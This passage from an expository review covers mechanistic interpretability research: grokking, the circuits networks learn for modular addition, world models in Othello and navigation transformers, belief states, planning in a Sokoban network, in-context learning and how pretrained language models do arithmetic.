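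Many of these experiments use modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol rather than as digits, so it has to learn how the symbols are related from the sums alone.

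### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for a mathematical operation and tested them on the rest. They compare filling in the missing entries to solving a Sudoku. In their best-known example, the operation was division modulo 97 and the training set was half the table. The network got almost all the training pairs right within 1,000 steps. It had very little success with the other pairs until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to get almost all of them right. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

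The delay depends on the amount of training data. One task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects, like the cups in the state-tracking problem. When the training set was between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With large training sets there was hardly any delay. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized their training pairs but never generalized, even with 95 per cent of the table.

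Grokking alone doesn't show that a network has found an algorithm, so researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out what it has learned. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on image tasks and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

### Adding by rotation

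Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830. The network soon got all of these right, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training set to generalize to the remaining pairs.

The network had plenty of room to memorize. Its dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters, which could hold some 177,000 bits even at the lower estimate of 0.78 bits per parameter. The answers to all 12,769 sums take up only about 87,000 bits. Yet the network ended up with a method that works as follows:

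1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is called the frequency and determines how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using two identities from trigonometry:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
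   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.
4. It adds up the scores from the five circles and chooses the answer with the highest total.

Wrapping round needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

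On a 12-hour clock with a frequency of 1, each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 3, we place 10 at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) lies at 30°, which is one o'clock.

One o'clock scores 1, but twelve and two o'clock are close behind at 0.866. A second circle with a frequency of 5, on which each hour is 150°, separates them:

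| Possible answer | Score, frequency 1 | Score, frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.866 | −0.866 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.866 | 0.866 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.134. With 113 numbers, a single circle would give it a lead of only about 0.0015, so the network needs several circles.

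### Removing parts of the network

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing or replacing parts of the network (ablation) and measuring the effect on the loss, the error that training reduces.

They first looked at the 512 units between the attention layer and the output. In each of 433 units, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation. When they replaced these units' activations with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy stayed the same.

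They then removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. They also identified ten directions in the activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, above the 4.73 that a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

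This is much stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because removing the supposed variables makes the network fail, while removing everything else slightly improves its performance. By contrast, when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the plane that seemed to hold the carry in a language model's addition, accuracy hardly changed. Nanda and colleagues could also test every possible input, so the table can't contain hidden exceptions.

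The circuit can't add numbers outside the table, though, because it has no input for the number 113 and would need further training to use one. The parity network, by contrast, could process strings a thousand times longer than those in its training set.

### From memorizing to the general circuit

Knowing the final circuit, Nanda and colleagues could go back and follow its growth. They calculated the loss in two ways, once using only the five key frequencies and once, on the training pairs, leaving them out. A memorized table should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should do it little harm. They found three phases:

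- **Memorization, up to pass 1,400.** The network learned its training pairs, and removing the key frequencies made little difference.
- **Circuit formation, from pass 1,400 to 9,400.** Removing the key frequencies did more and more harm on the training pairs, so the network was coming to rely on the circuit. It still failed on the held-out pairs.
- **Cleanup, from pass 9,400 to 14,000.** The weights shrank sharply, and the loss on the held-out pairs suddenly fell.

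The jump in performance therefore came after the general method had developed gradually alongside the memorized one. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that keeps pulling weights towards zero. The general method works with smaller weights than the memorized one, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Their networks never generalized on this task without weight decay or some similar pressure. This can't be true of every set-up, because the network in Power and colleagues' million-step example generalized without weight decay.

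*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks, like transformers, solve modular addition with a small number of frequencies.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that learn the same task equally well may learn different procedures. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks to add modulo 59. They called the method above the Clock and found another, which they called the Pizza.

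A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), and the point halfway between 12 and 1 is (0.933, 0.25). Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, at 15°, because both pairs add up to one o'clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

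The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

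The method a network learned depended on its design. Networks whose attention was fixed in advance tended to learn the Pizza, and those with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed one design into the other, the learned method switched fairly abruptly. Many networks learned neither method in a pure form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

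McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of one general strategy, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose the answer on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. The first fact narrows it to 1, 4, 7 or 10, the second narrows it to 1, 5 or 9, and only 1 is on both lists. A prime number such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each frequency still narrows the answer to an approximate group, and only the correct answer fits all the groups well. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the modulus.

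In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks and examined the values that reach its units after attention. The values formed a filled disc, as expected from averaging, instead of the circle expected from adding angles.

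This dispute is about the second step of the method, how a network gets from two points to their sum. Everyone involved agrees that these networks place numbers on circles and combine evidence from several frequencies. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail the description includes, just as the same lift can be described by a model with floors or by a circuit of logic gates. But the dispute also shows that a well-tested account of a tiny network can be wrong about an important step.

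*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the rotation account to the task of combining rearrangements, but McCracken and colleagues report that a later team found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions.

### A rule with one entry missing

A critic could say that the modular addition network is still interpolating. Once the numbers are on circles, nearby points have nearby sums, so the network may just be blending similar cases. Gray (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen: Proof of Computation Beyond Interpolation*.

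The task is to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and all change at once by a fixed rule. In the main experiment, a cell's next value is the parity of three bits, its own and those of its two neighbours. This rule has eight entries, one for each three-bit pattern. Gray hid one entry by giving the network no feedback on its predictions wherever that pattern occurred.

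Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose correct answer is 1. Its closest neighbours (110, 101 and 011) have the opposite answer, as always with parity. A vote among the seven visible patterns also gives the wrong answer, by four to three. Gray proves that random forests and several standard methods that rely on similarity must get the hidden entry wrong, whichever it is.

The transformer could learn the entry only from its effects on later steps. It had to predict four time steps, using its predictions for each step as the input for the next. A wrong value at a hidden position could then cause later errors at positions where the network did get feedback, and gradient descent could trace these errors back to the wrong value. Gray checked that two steps contain enough information to determine all the hidden values, while a single step contains none.

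A run counted as a success if it got at least 70 per cent of the hidden positions right, and the best runs got all of them right. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. Gray then trained networks for 220 passes on the six patterns for which every run had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. On a different rule, networks that predicted only one step never succeeded. They scored 63.1 per cent, about the same as always guessing the most common hidden value.

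The word "proof" is justified for the narrow claim that transformers can do more than blend labelled examples by similarity, because one clear counterexample is enough to establish it and Gray provides several. But the theorems cover methods that learn only from the seven visible entries, and the transformer also had the later time steps. When Gray gave the simpler methods data from later steps too, a large random forest still scored below 1 per cent, but a nearest-neighbour method scored about 42 per cent.

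The experiment also doesn't rule out a lookup table. The rule has only eight entries, so once training has filled in the missing one, the network could store them all. Gray's proof that a transformer can carry out any such rule uses a lookup table of eight units, each of which responds to exactly one pattern. Gray also fitted a polynomial to the outputs of two successful networks and took its form as confirmation that they compute parity. But a polynomial with eight coefficients can fit any rule with eight entries, so the fit only restates the networks' outputs.

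A second experiment tested whether a transformer could combine familiar operations in a new way. Gray used seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63 and withheld one of the 49 ordered pairs of operations at a time. The transformer had to identify the two operations from an example and apply them to another number. It got 41.8 per cent of the withheld cases right on average, compared with 4.3 per cent for the best similarity method. However, a simple program that learned a table for each operation and then tried every pair scored over 99 per cent on the seven pairs for which Gray reports its results. The transformer did more than blend examples, but it hadn't learned a reliable procedure.

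### School mathematics from scratch

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on computer-generated, school-style math word problems in which some quantities depend on others. The models learned to solve problems that took more steps than any in their training data. Before a model wrote its first step, the researchers could use probes to identify from its activations which quantities it would need for the answer. This suggests that the models planned their solutions, though probes alone can't establish that. In a follow-up the same year, the team found that models became more accurate if their training data included mistakes followed by corrections.

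A network may not compute the intermediate values that a person would. In *Towards Computational Provenance*, Belay (2026) trained transformers on a short chain of modular sums, giving them only the final answers. The transformers learned the task perfectly, but when Belay examined one of them with linear probes, he found no sign of the expected intermediate values. The network didn't strictly need them, because the whole chain reduces to the remainder when 5(a + b + c) + d is divided by 8, where the inputs a, b, c and d are numbers from 0 to 15. It may have computed the answer more directly, or it may have stored the intermediate values in a form that linear probes can't detect.

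### What carries over to large models

These experiments show that gradient descent can replace memorized answers with a general method that nobody supplied, in networks built from the same parts as large language models. This refutes the claim that such networks can only store and blend examples. The modular addition network invented an algorithm in the first sense of the word, though people had long known the mathematics.

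Large models may not learn in the same way. The small networks were trained on a few thousand examples, repeated thousands of times, often under strong weight decay. Developers usually train large models on most of their text only once or a few times, and Power and colleagues found that the delay between memorizing and generalizing mostly disappears when data is plentiful. A large model must also use the same weights for a huge number of tasks, most of which have no exact rule.

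The methods of analysis are also hard to scale up. Nanda and colleagues note that theirs took a lot of manual work, and that even knowing the circuit, they couldn't have predicted when the network would generalize. They measured progress by the frequencies in the finished circuit, which they could identify only after training. For a large model, researchers rarely know in advance what the finished circuit will look like, and they can't test the model on every possible input.

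## Running states that hold a board, a belief, a plan or a learning procedure

The finished parity network needs to store only one bit, and the modular addition network only has to combine two numbers. Many sequences describe a more complex situation that changes as the sequence goes on, such as a game or a journey. Researchers often call a network's internal record of such a situation a world model. A recurrent network can update this record step by step, while a transformer has to compute it in a fixed number of layers.

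### A board

The Othello transformer that Yetman cites against the lookup table may have used many local rules or kept track of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran the experiment and looked inside the network to find out which (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022).

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the discs' current colours, which a list of past moves doesn't show directly.

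The eight-layer network learned to predict the next move by training on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move appeared as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

Li and colleagues then trained small nonlinear probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes on the seventh layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network, so the probes weren't simply working out the board themselves.

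To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe reported different contents for one square, then let the network continue. They compared the legal moves on the altered board with an equal number of the network's most probable moves and counted the mismatches. The average was 0.12 per case, against 2.68 for an unaltered network. For positions that no legal game can reach, which the network could not have stored during training, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

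Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time. Earlier linear probes for black, white or empty had error rates above 20 per cent, which had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Those probes did badly because finding a disc's colour requires combining "mine or yours" with whose turn it is, a parity problem on two bits that no linear probe can solve.

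This also made the intervention simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream. The network then made 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the change. These swaps are more convincing than many of those that Sutter and colleagues criticized, because an alignment map is trained on the success of the swaps themselves. These probes were trained only to read the board, and their directions also controlled the moves.

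The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this happened more and more as the game went on. This does not fully fit the usual account, described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But changing the board still changed the moves in these late positions, with 0.112 errors per case.

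The board is a state that the transformer works out afresh at each position, mostly in parallel, rather than by replaying the game. The network also records which discs each move flips, but its eight layers are too few to build the current board by applying the changes from up to 60 moves one after another. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could read the board even from a network with a single layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

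### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network can make almost perfect predictions with a poor world model, or with none. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

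They therefore propose two stricter tests for any situation that a finite automaton can describe. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the network identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

Their main example is a transformer that learned turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Given a start and a destination that it had never seen together, it produced the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Probes could read its current location from the activations with 91 per cent accuracy. But two routes to the same corner, with the same destination ahead, should leave a driver with the same options, and the network treated them alike only 10 per cent of the time.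 A network trained on random walks through the city did better, as did one of the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues:

| Training data | Number of sequences | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes in Manhattan | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random walks in Manhattan | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello championship games | about 112,000 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello games | 20 million | 0.98 | 1.00 |

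(The distinction column gives the share of distinguishing continuations that the network recognised. A perfect world model would score 1 in both columns.)

The scores matter in practice. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell below 10 per cent. Even with half of its turns replaced, the random-walk network still found a valid route 97 per cent of the time. The Othello network trained on random games was almost as robust, but the one trained on championship games failed nearly every game once a tenth of its moves were replaced.

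Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk network's directions. It contained streets that had impossible orientations and crossed over others. When they instead added random errors to correct directions, at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's map.

The compression test is strict, however. A network fails on a pair of sequences if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a step to which it assigns a high enough probability after one sequence but a probability below 1 per cent after the other. A network could therefore score 0.50 with a map that is right almost everywhere. The comparison between random and purposeful data is also less clear than it looks, because the random datasets were far larger. Even so, one network, the Othello network trained on random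 games, passes on every measure, and its board is about as well established as any world model in a trained transformer.

### Planets without gravity

A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network builds on its world model when it learns something new. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions. They then trained it further to output the force of gravity on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

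The network predicted forces poorly. When a program searched for the formula that best fit its predictions, it found a different one for each sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that was given the masses, relative positions and velocities directly. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics.

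They found something similar with Othello. A network trained further to report the board often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the right one, so the network had recovered "enough of" the board to play legally. On new tasks that assigned arbitrary labels to boards, a transformer trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at giving the same label to two games that had reached the same position.

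This is consistent with the interventions, because a network can use the board to choose moves while further training draws on other features that are easier to reach. Failing to find Newton's law also doesn't show that a network has only heuristics. The force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly does, so a network could predict the orbit almost perfectly without representing that mass. But this doesn't explain why some of the recovered formulas leave out distance.

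Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the design of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. Before training, two neighbouring intervals are no more alike to the network than two distant ones, so it has to learn which positions are close together. It can hardly compute a force that depends on distance unless it learns this accurately. The published network had learned it only roughly. The best linear reading of its tokens accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds.

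Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The method their networks learned then depended on how many past positions they received as input. A network given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it, the shape the astronomer Johannes Kepler used to describe orbits, and continued the curve. When the input included only the most recent positions, the network came to represent forces. Newtonian mechanics needs only these positions because, over short intervals, the last two determine the next one.

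The criticism seems right but incomplete. Continuing an ellipse is also a general method, though it doesn't extend to other problems as Newton's does. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for when they shortened the network's view, and good prediction alone had not led the network to that law. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, likewise improved forecasts of planetary motion by training transformers to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. They also warn that reporting a physical quantity more accurately doesn't necessarily make long forecasts more reliable.

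### A belief

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, but many sequences give only partial evidence about what produced them. The best a predictor can do then is keep a probability for each possibility. Statisticians call this set of probabilities a belief state, though the term doesn't imply that the predictor believes anything in the ordinary sense.

Suppose a hidden machine is in state A or state B. At each step it prints a symbol, which is 1 with probability 0.2 in state A and 0.8 in state B, and is otherwise 0. It then switches to the other state with probability 0.1. Let p be the probability that it is in B, starting at 0.5. If we read a 1, we update p in two steps:

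1. Weigh the evidence: p = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.
2. Allow for a switch: p = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

When p is 0.74, a second 1 raises it to 0.835 and a 0 lowers it to 0.433. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is 0.644 at p = 0.74. The value of p is the only information about the past needed for prediction.

With three hidden states, a belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can draw as a point inside a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state. For some processes, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern whose small parts resemble the whole. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of such a process. They recorded its residual stream for all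 inputs and looked for the two-dimensional view of these vectors that best matched the belief states. This view closely reproduced the fractal, and the match was associated with lower prediction error.

The training data contained only the symbols, not the hidden states. The finding is still less surprising than the picture suggests, because in the two-state example anyone who knows the correct probability for the next symbol can calculate p from it. An accurate predictor must therefore contain the belief in some form. The experiment shows that this form is simple and largely preserves the distances between beliefs. A linear projection is a kind of probe, so on its own it can't show that later layers use the belief. It is good evidence, however, that training on symbols alone can produce a summary of the evidence instead of a list of past sequences.

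### A plan

A record of the present can help with prediction, but a player may also need a record of what it will do next. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines a network with 1.29 million parameters that updates its hidden state several times before each move. Researchers had already noticed that the network plays better with extra computation before it moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that the share of puzzles it solves rises by 4.7 per cent when it receives the opening position ten times before it has to move. Repeating the position adds no information, so the gain, which a lookup table would not show, has to come from further updates to the hidden state.

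Probes trained to read future actions from the hidden state found a plan that the network usually carried out. Interventions on the hidden state confirmed that this plan affects the moves. Each internal update brought the plan closer to the final sequence of moves.

The network also seems to gain planning time by making extra moves. It sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started before making a push that it can't undo. During these circles, the probed plan changed 60 per cent faster than at other times. When the researchers gave a small reward for standing still, the network spent more of these steps standing still, but their total number stayed the same. This suggests that the circles had been a way of waiting.

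It is less certain what kind of search produces the plan. In 2024 the researchers found no record in the network of how good each plan was, and the network's thinking time didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains much of how the network represents its future moves and builds paths from them. It also cites another team's 2025 work, whose probes and interventions suggested that the search runs from both the boxes and their targets. That suggestion is based on how the plans looked as they developed, which is weaker evidence than there is for the plans existing and guiding the moves.

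In contrast to the Othello transformer, this network does revise its state over time, and the revisions improve its play. (Whether language models also plan ahead is a separate matter, which researchers have studied in rhyming verse.)

### A way of learning

In 2016 two groups, led by Jane Wang and Yan Duan, trained recurrent networks whose running state could hold the results of learning. One test problem was a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, where the player has to try the machines to find a good one without wasting too many turns on bad ones. The rates changed with each new problem, and the network received its last choice and the resulting reward as input. During training, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to increase the network's total reward over each problem.

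The researchers then froze the weights and gave the networks new slot machines. The networks tried different machines, came to favour the ones that paid, and did about as well as strategies mathematicians had designed for this problem. Since only the activations could change, the hidden state must have held what the network had learned, such as which machine paid more often. This is called meta-learning, because slow learning in the weights produces a faster way of learning in the activations. It is the clearest case of the second sense of invention, in which a running state carries out a learned procedure. The procedure depends on the kinds of problem in training, and there is no reason to expect it to work on very different ones.

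Language models do something similar when they pick up a task from a few examples in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. But a network that appears to be learning a new task may only be recognising one it already learned in training.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) separated these possibilities with a two-layer transformer trained on sequences drawn from ten symbols. A Markov chain generated each sequence, so the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the current one and can be written as a 10 × 10 table. The researchers drew K such tables at random and used only these in training. The network's input did not identify which table had generated a sequence.

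The network can predict the next symbol well in two ways. It can count which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the current one. If the current symbol is 3, and earlier 3s were followed by 7, 7 and 2, then 7 has followed two times out of three. Counting works for any chain. The network can also work out which of the K stored tables best fits the sequence and use that table's probabilities. The second method needs less of the sequence, but fails for a chain that isn't among the K.

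Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each:

- **Counting.** The first attention layer writes into each position which symbol came before it. The second finds the positions where that symbol matches the current one and averages the symbols that stand there. This circuit is known as an induction head.
- **Recognising.** The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the second averages these codes over the whole sequence. The average, called a task vector, indicates which chain is at work. The last block of the network combines it with the current symbol to look up the probabilities.

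To test the second account, they took the task vector from a chain B sequence and inserted it while the network was reading a chain A sequence. The network then predicted the next symbol according to chain B's table.

The circuit a network ends up with depends on K, the number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to recognise them and never learned to count pairs. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, it first learned to count pairs and later switched to recognising the chains, which is the reverse of grokking. With more than that, it should keep counting pairs however long it is trained.

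The two thresholds have different causes. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form whatever K is, while memorizing takes longer when there are more tables to store. At the lower threshold, counting and memorizing develop equally fast, and whichever circuit gets ahead reduces the pressure to develop the other. Two further experiments support this explanation. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the growth of the counting circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they told the network which chain it was reading, which made memorizing easier, the threshold rose tenfold.

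The upper threshold seems to exist because the network can't reliably store and retrieve so many tables. Its value is less certain, because a network that hasn't switched might still do so with more training. The figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating how the time before the switch grew with K, and another method gave about 5,000.

Even the network that memorizes has to do some inference. It stores the chains' transition tables, but it must work out which chain produced each sequence, and it has never read those sequences before. The form of the circuit also doesn't show whether a network can handle only the chains it memorized. In a simplified version of the recognising circuit, with a large enough task vector and enough chains, the vector could carry the transition probabilities, and the circuit then worked on new chains.

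### Gradient descent in the activations

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues made a bolder claim in 2023, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They argued that a transformer can train a small model inside its activations as it reads examples. The simplest case is linear regression, where the input contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the network has to predict y for a new vector x. Suppose the inner model predicts w · x and starts with w = 0. The squared error on the examples is

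L(w) = ½ Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)²

At w = 0, the direction that reduces this error fastest is Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step of size η therefore gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for x becomes

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer without the usual softmax computes exactly this, with x as the query and each example supplying a key xᵢ and a value yᵢ. For example, if (1, 0) goes with 2 and (0, 1) goes with 3, one step of size 1 gives w = (2, 3), and the prediction for (1, 1) is 5. More layers can carry out more steps. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that small trained transformers of this kind behaved much like their construction.

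The result shows that a forward pass can do what a training step does, and that training can find weights that make this happen. But the formula for a single step is also a weighted sum of the stored answers, with more weight on examples that resemble the new case. For a single step, "gradient descent" and "blending similar examples" therefore describe the same computation, and no intervention could distinguish them. They differ only over several steps, when the network has to correct errors left by earlier steps.

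The claim is also much too broad for transformers in general. It fits simplified networks on regression problems, where the natural way to learn is to adjust a set of coefficients. In the networks of Gibson and colleagues, the induction head estimates frequencies in a single matching operation, and the recognising circuit selects among tables that ordinary training had already put into the weights, so neither needs to improve an inner model step by step.

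## What goes on inside pretrained language models

Developers train large language models on general text, so nobody chooses in advance which procedures a model will learn. Researchers infer these procedures from probes and interventions, and the inferences are usually less certain than the measurements.

Addition is the best-studied case. Researchers can test all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and compare what they find with the method taught in schools.

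### Addition by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". These models represent every number in the test as a single token, so they must produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

Researchers replaced the output of one component of Llama3-8B at a time with that component's output on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where units in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce it.

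They then recorded how active each of these units was for every pair of numbers. One unit is active in subtraction when the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. Each unit raises the correct answer's score only slightly, but their combined effect gives it the highest score. Of the 3,200 most important units for each operation, 91 per cent fitted at least one pattern of this kind.

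Switching off all the units for one rule reduced accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that removing the arithmetic units ruins arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact.

Nikankin and colleagues infer that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums. In Pythia, these heuristics developed gradually during training, with no sign that one method replaced another as in grokking. The interventions show that the units matter, but they are weaker evidence that no algorithm coordinates those units. This is because the researchers looked for patterns that people can recognise in single units, and a procedure spread over many units could produce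 the same patterns.

### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as Llama 3.1 8B, but reached a different conclusion. They first examined how the models represent numbers, and found that the activations for a number fit a combination of a straight line and four circles, which they call a generalized helix. As the number increases, its representation moves along the line and around the circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

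They propose that the models add by combining angles, as in the Clock method for modular addition. For 36 + 59 the angles are as follows:

| Steps in the circle | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

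As in modular addition, the smaller circles separate answers that are close together on the largest circle, such as 94 and 95. The line separates 95 from 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the helix values for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. A general-purpose summary of the same size, nine values, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the method doesn't work with just any arrangement. But the general-purpose summary did better than the helix on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers with more than the helix.

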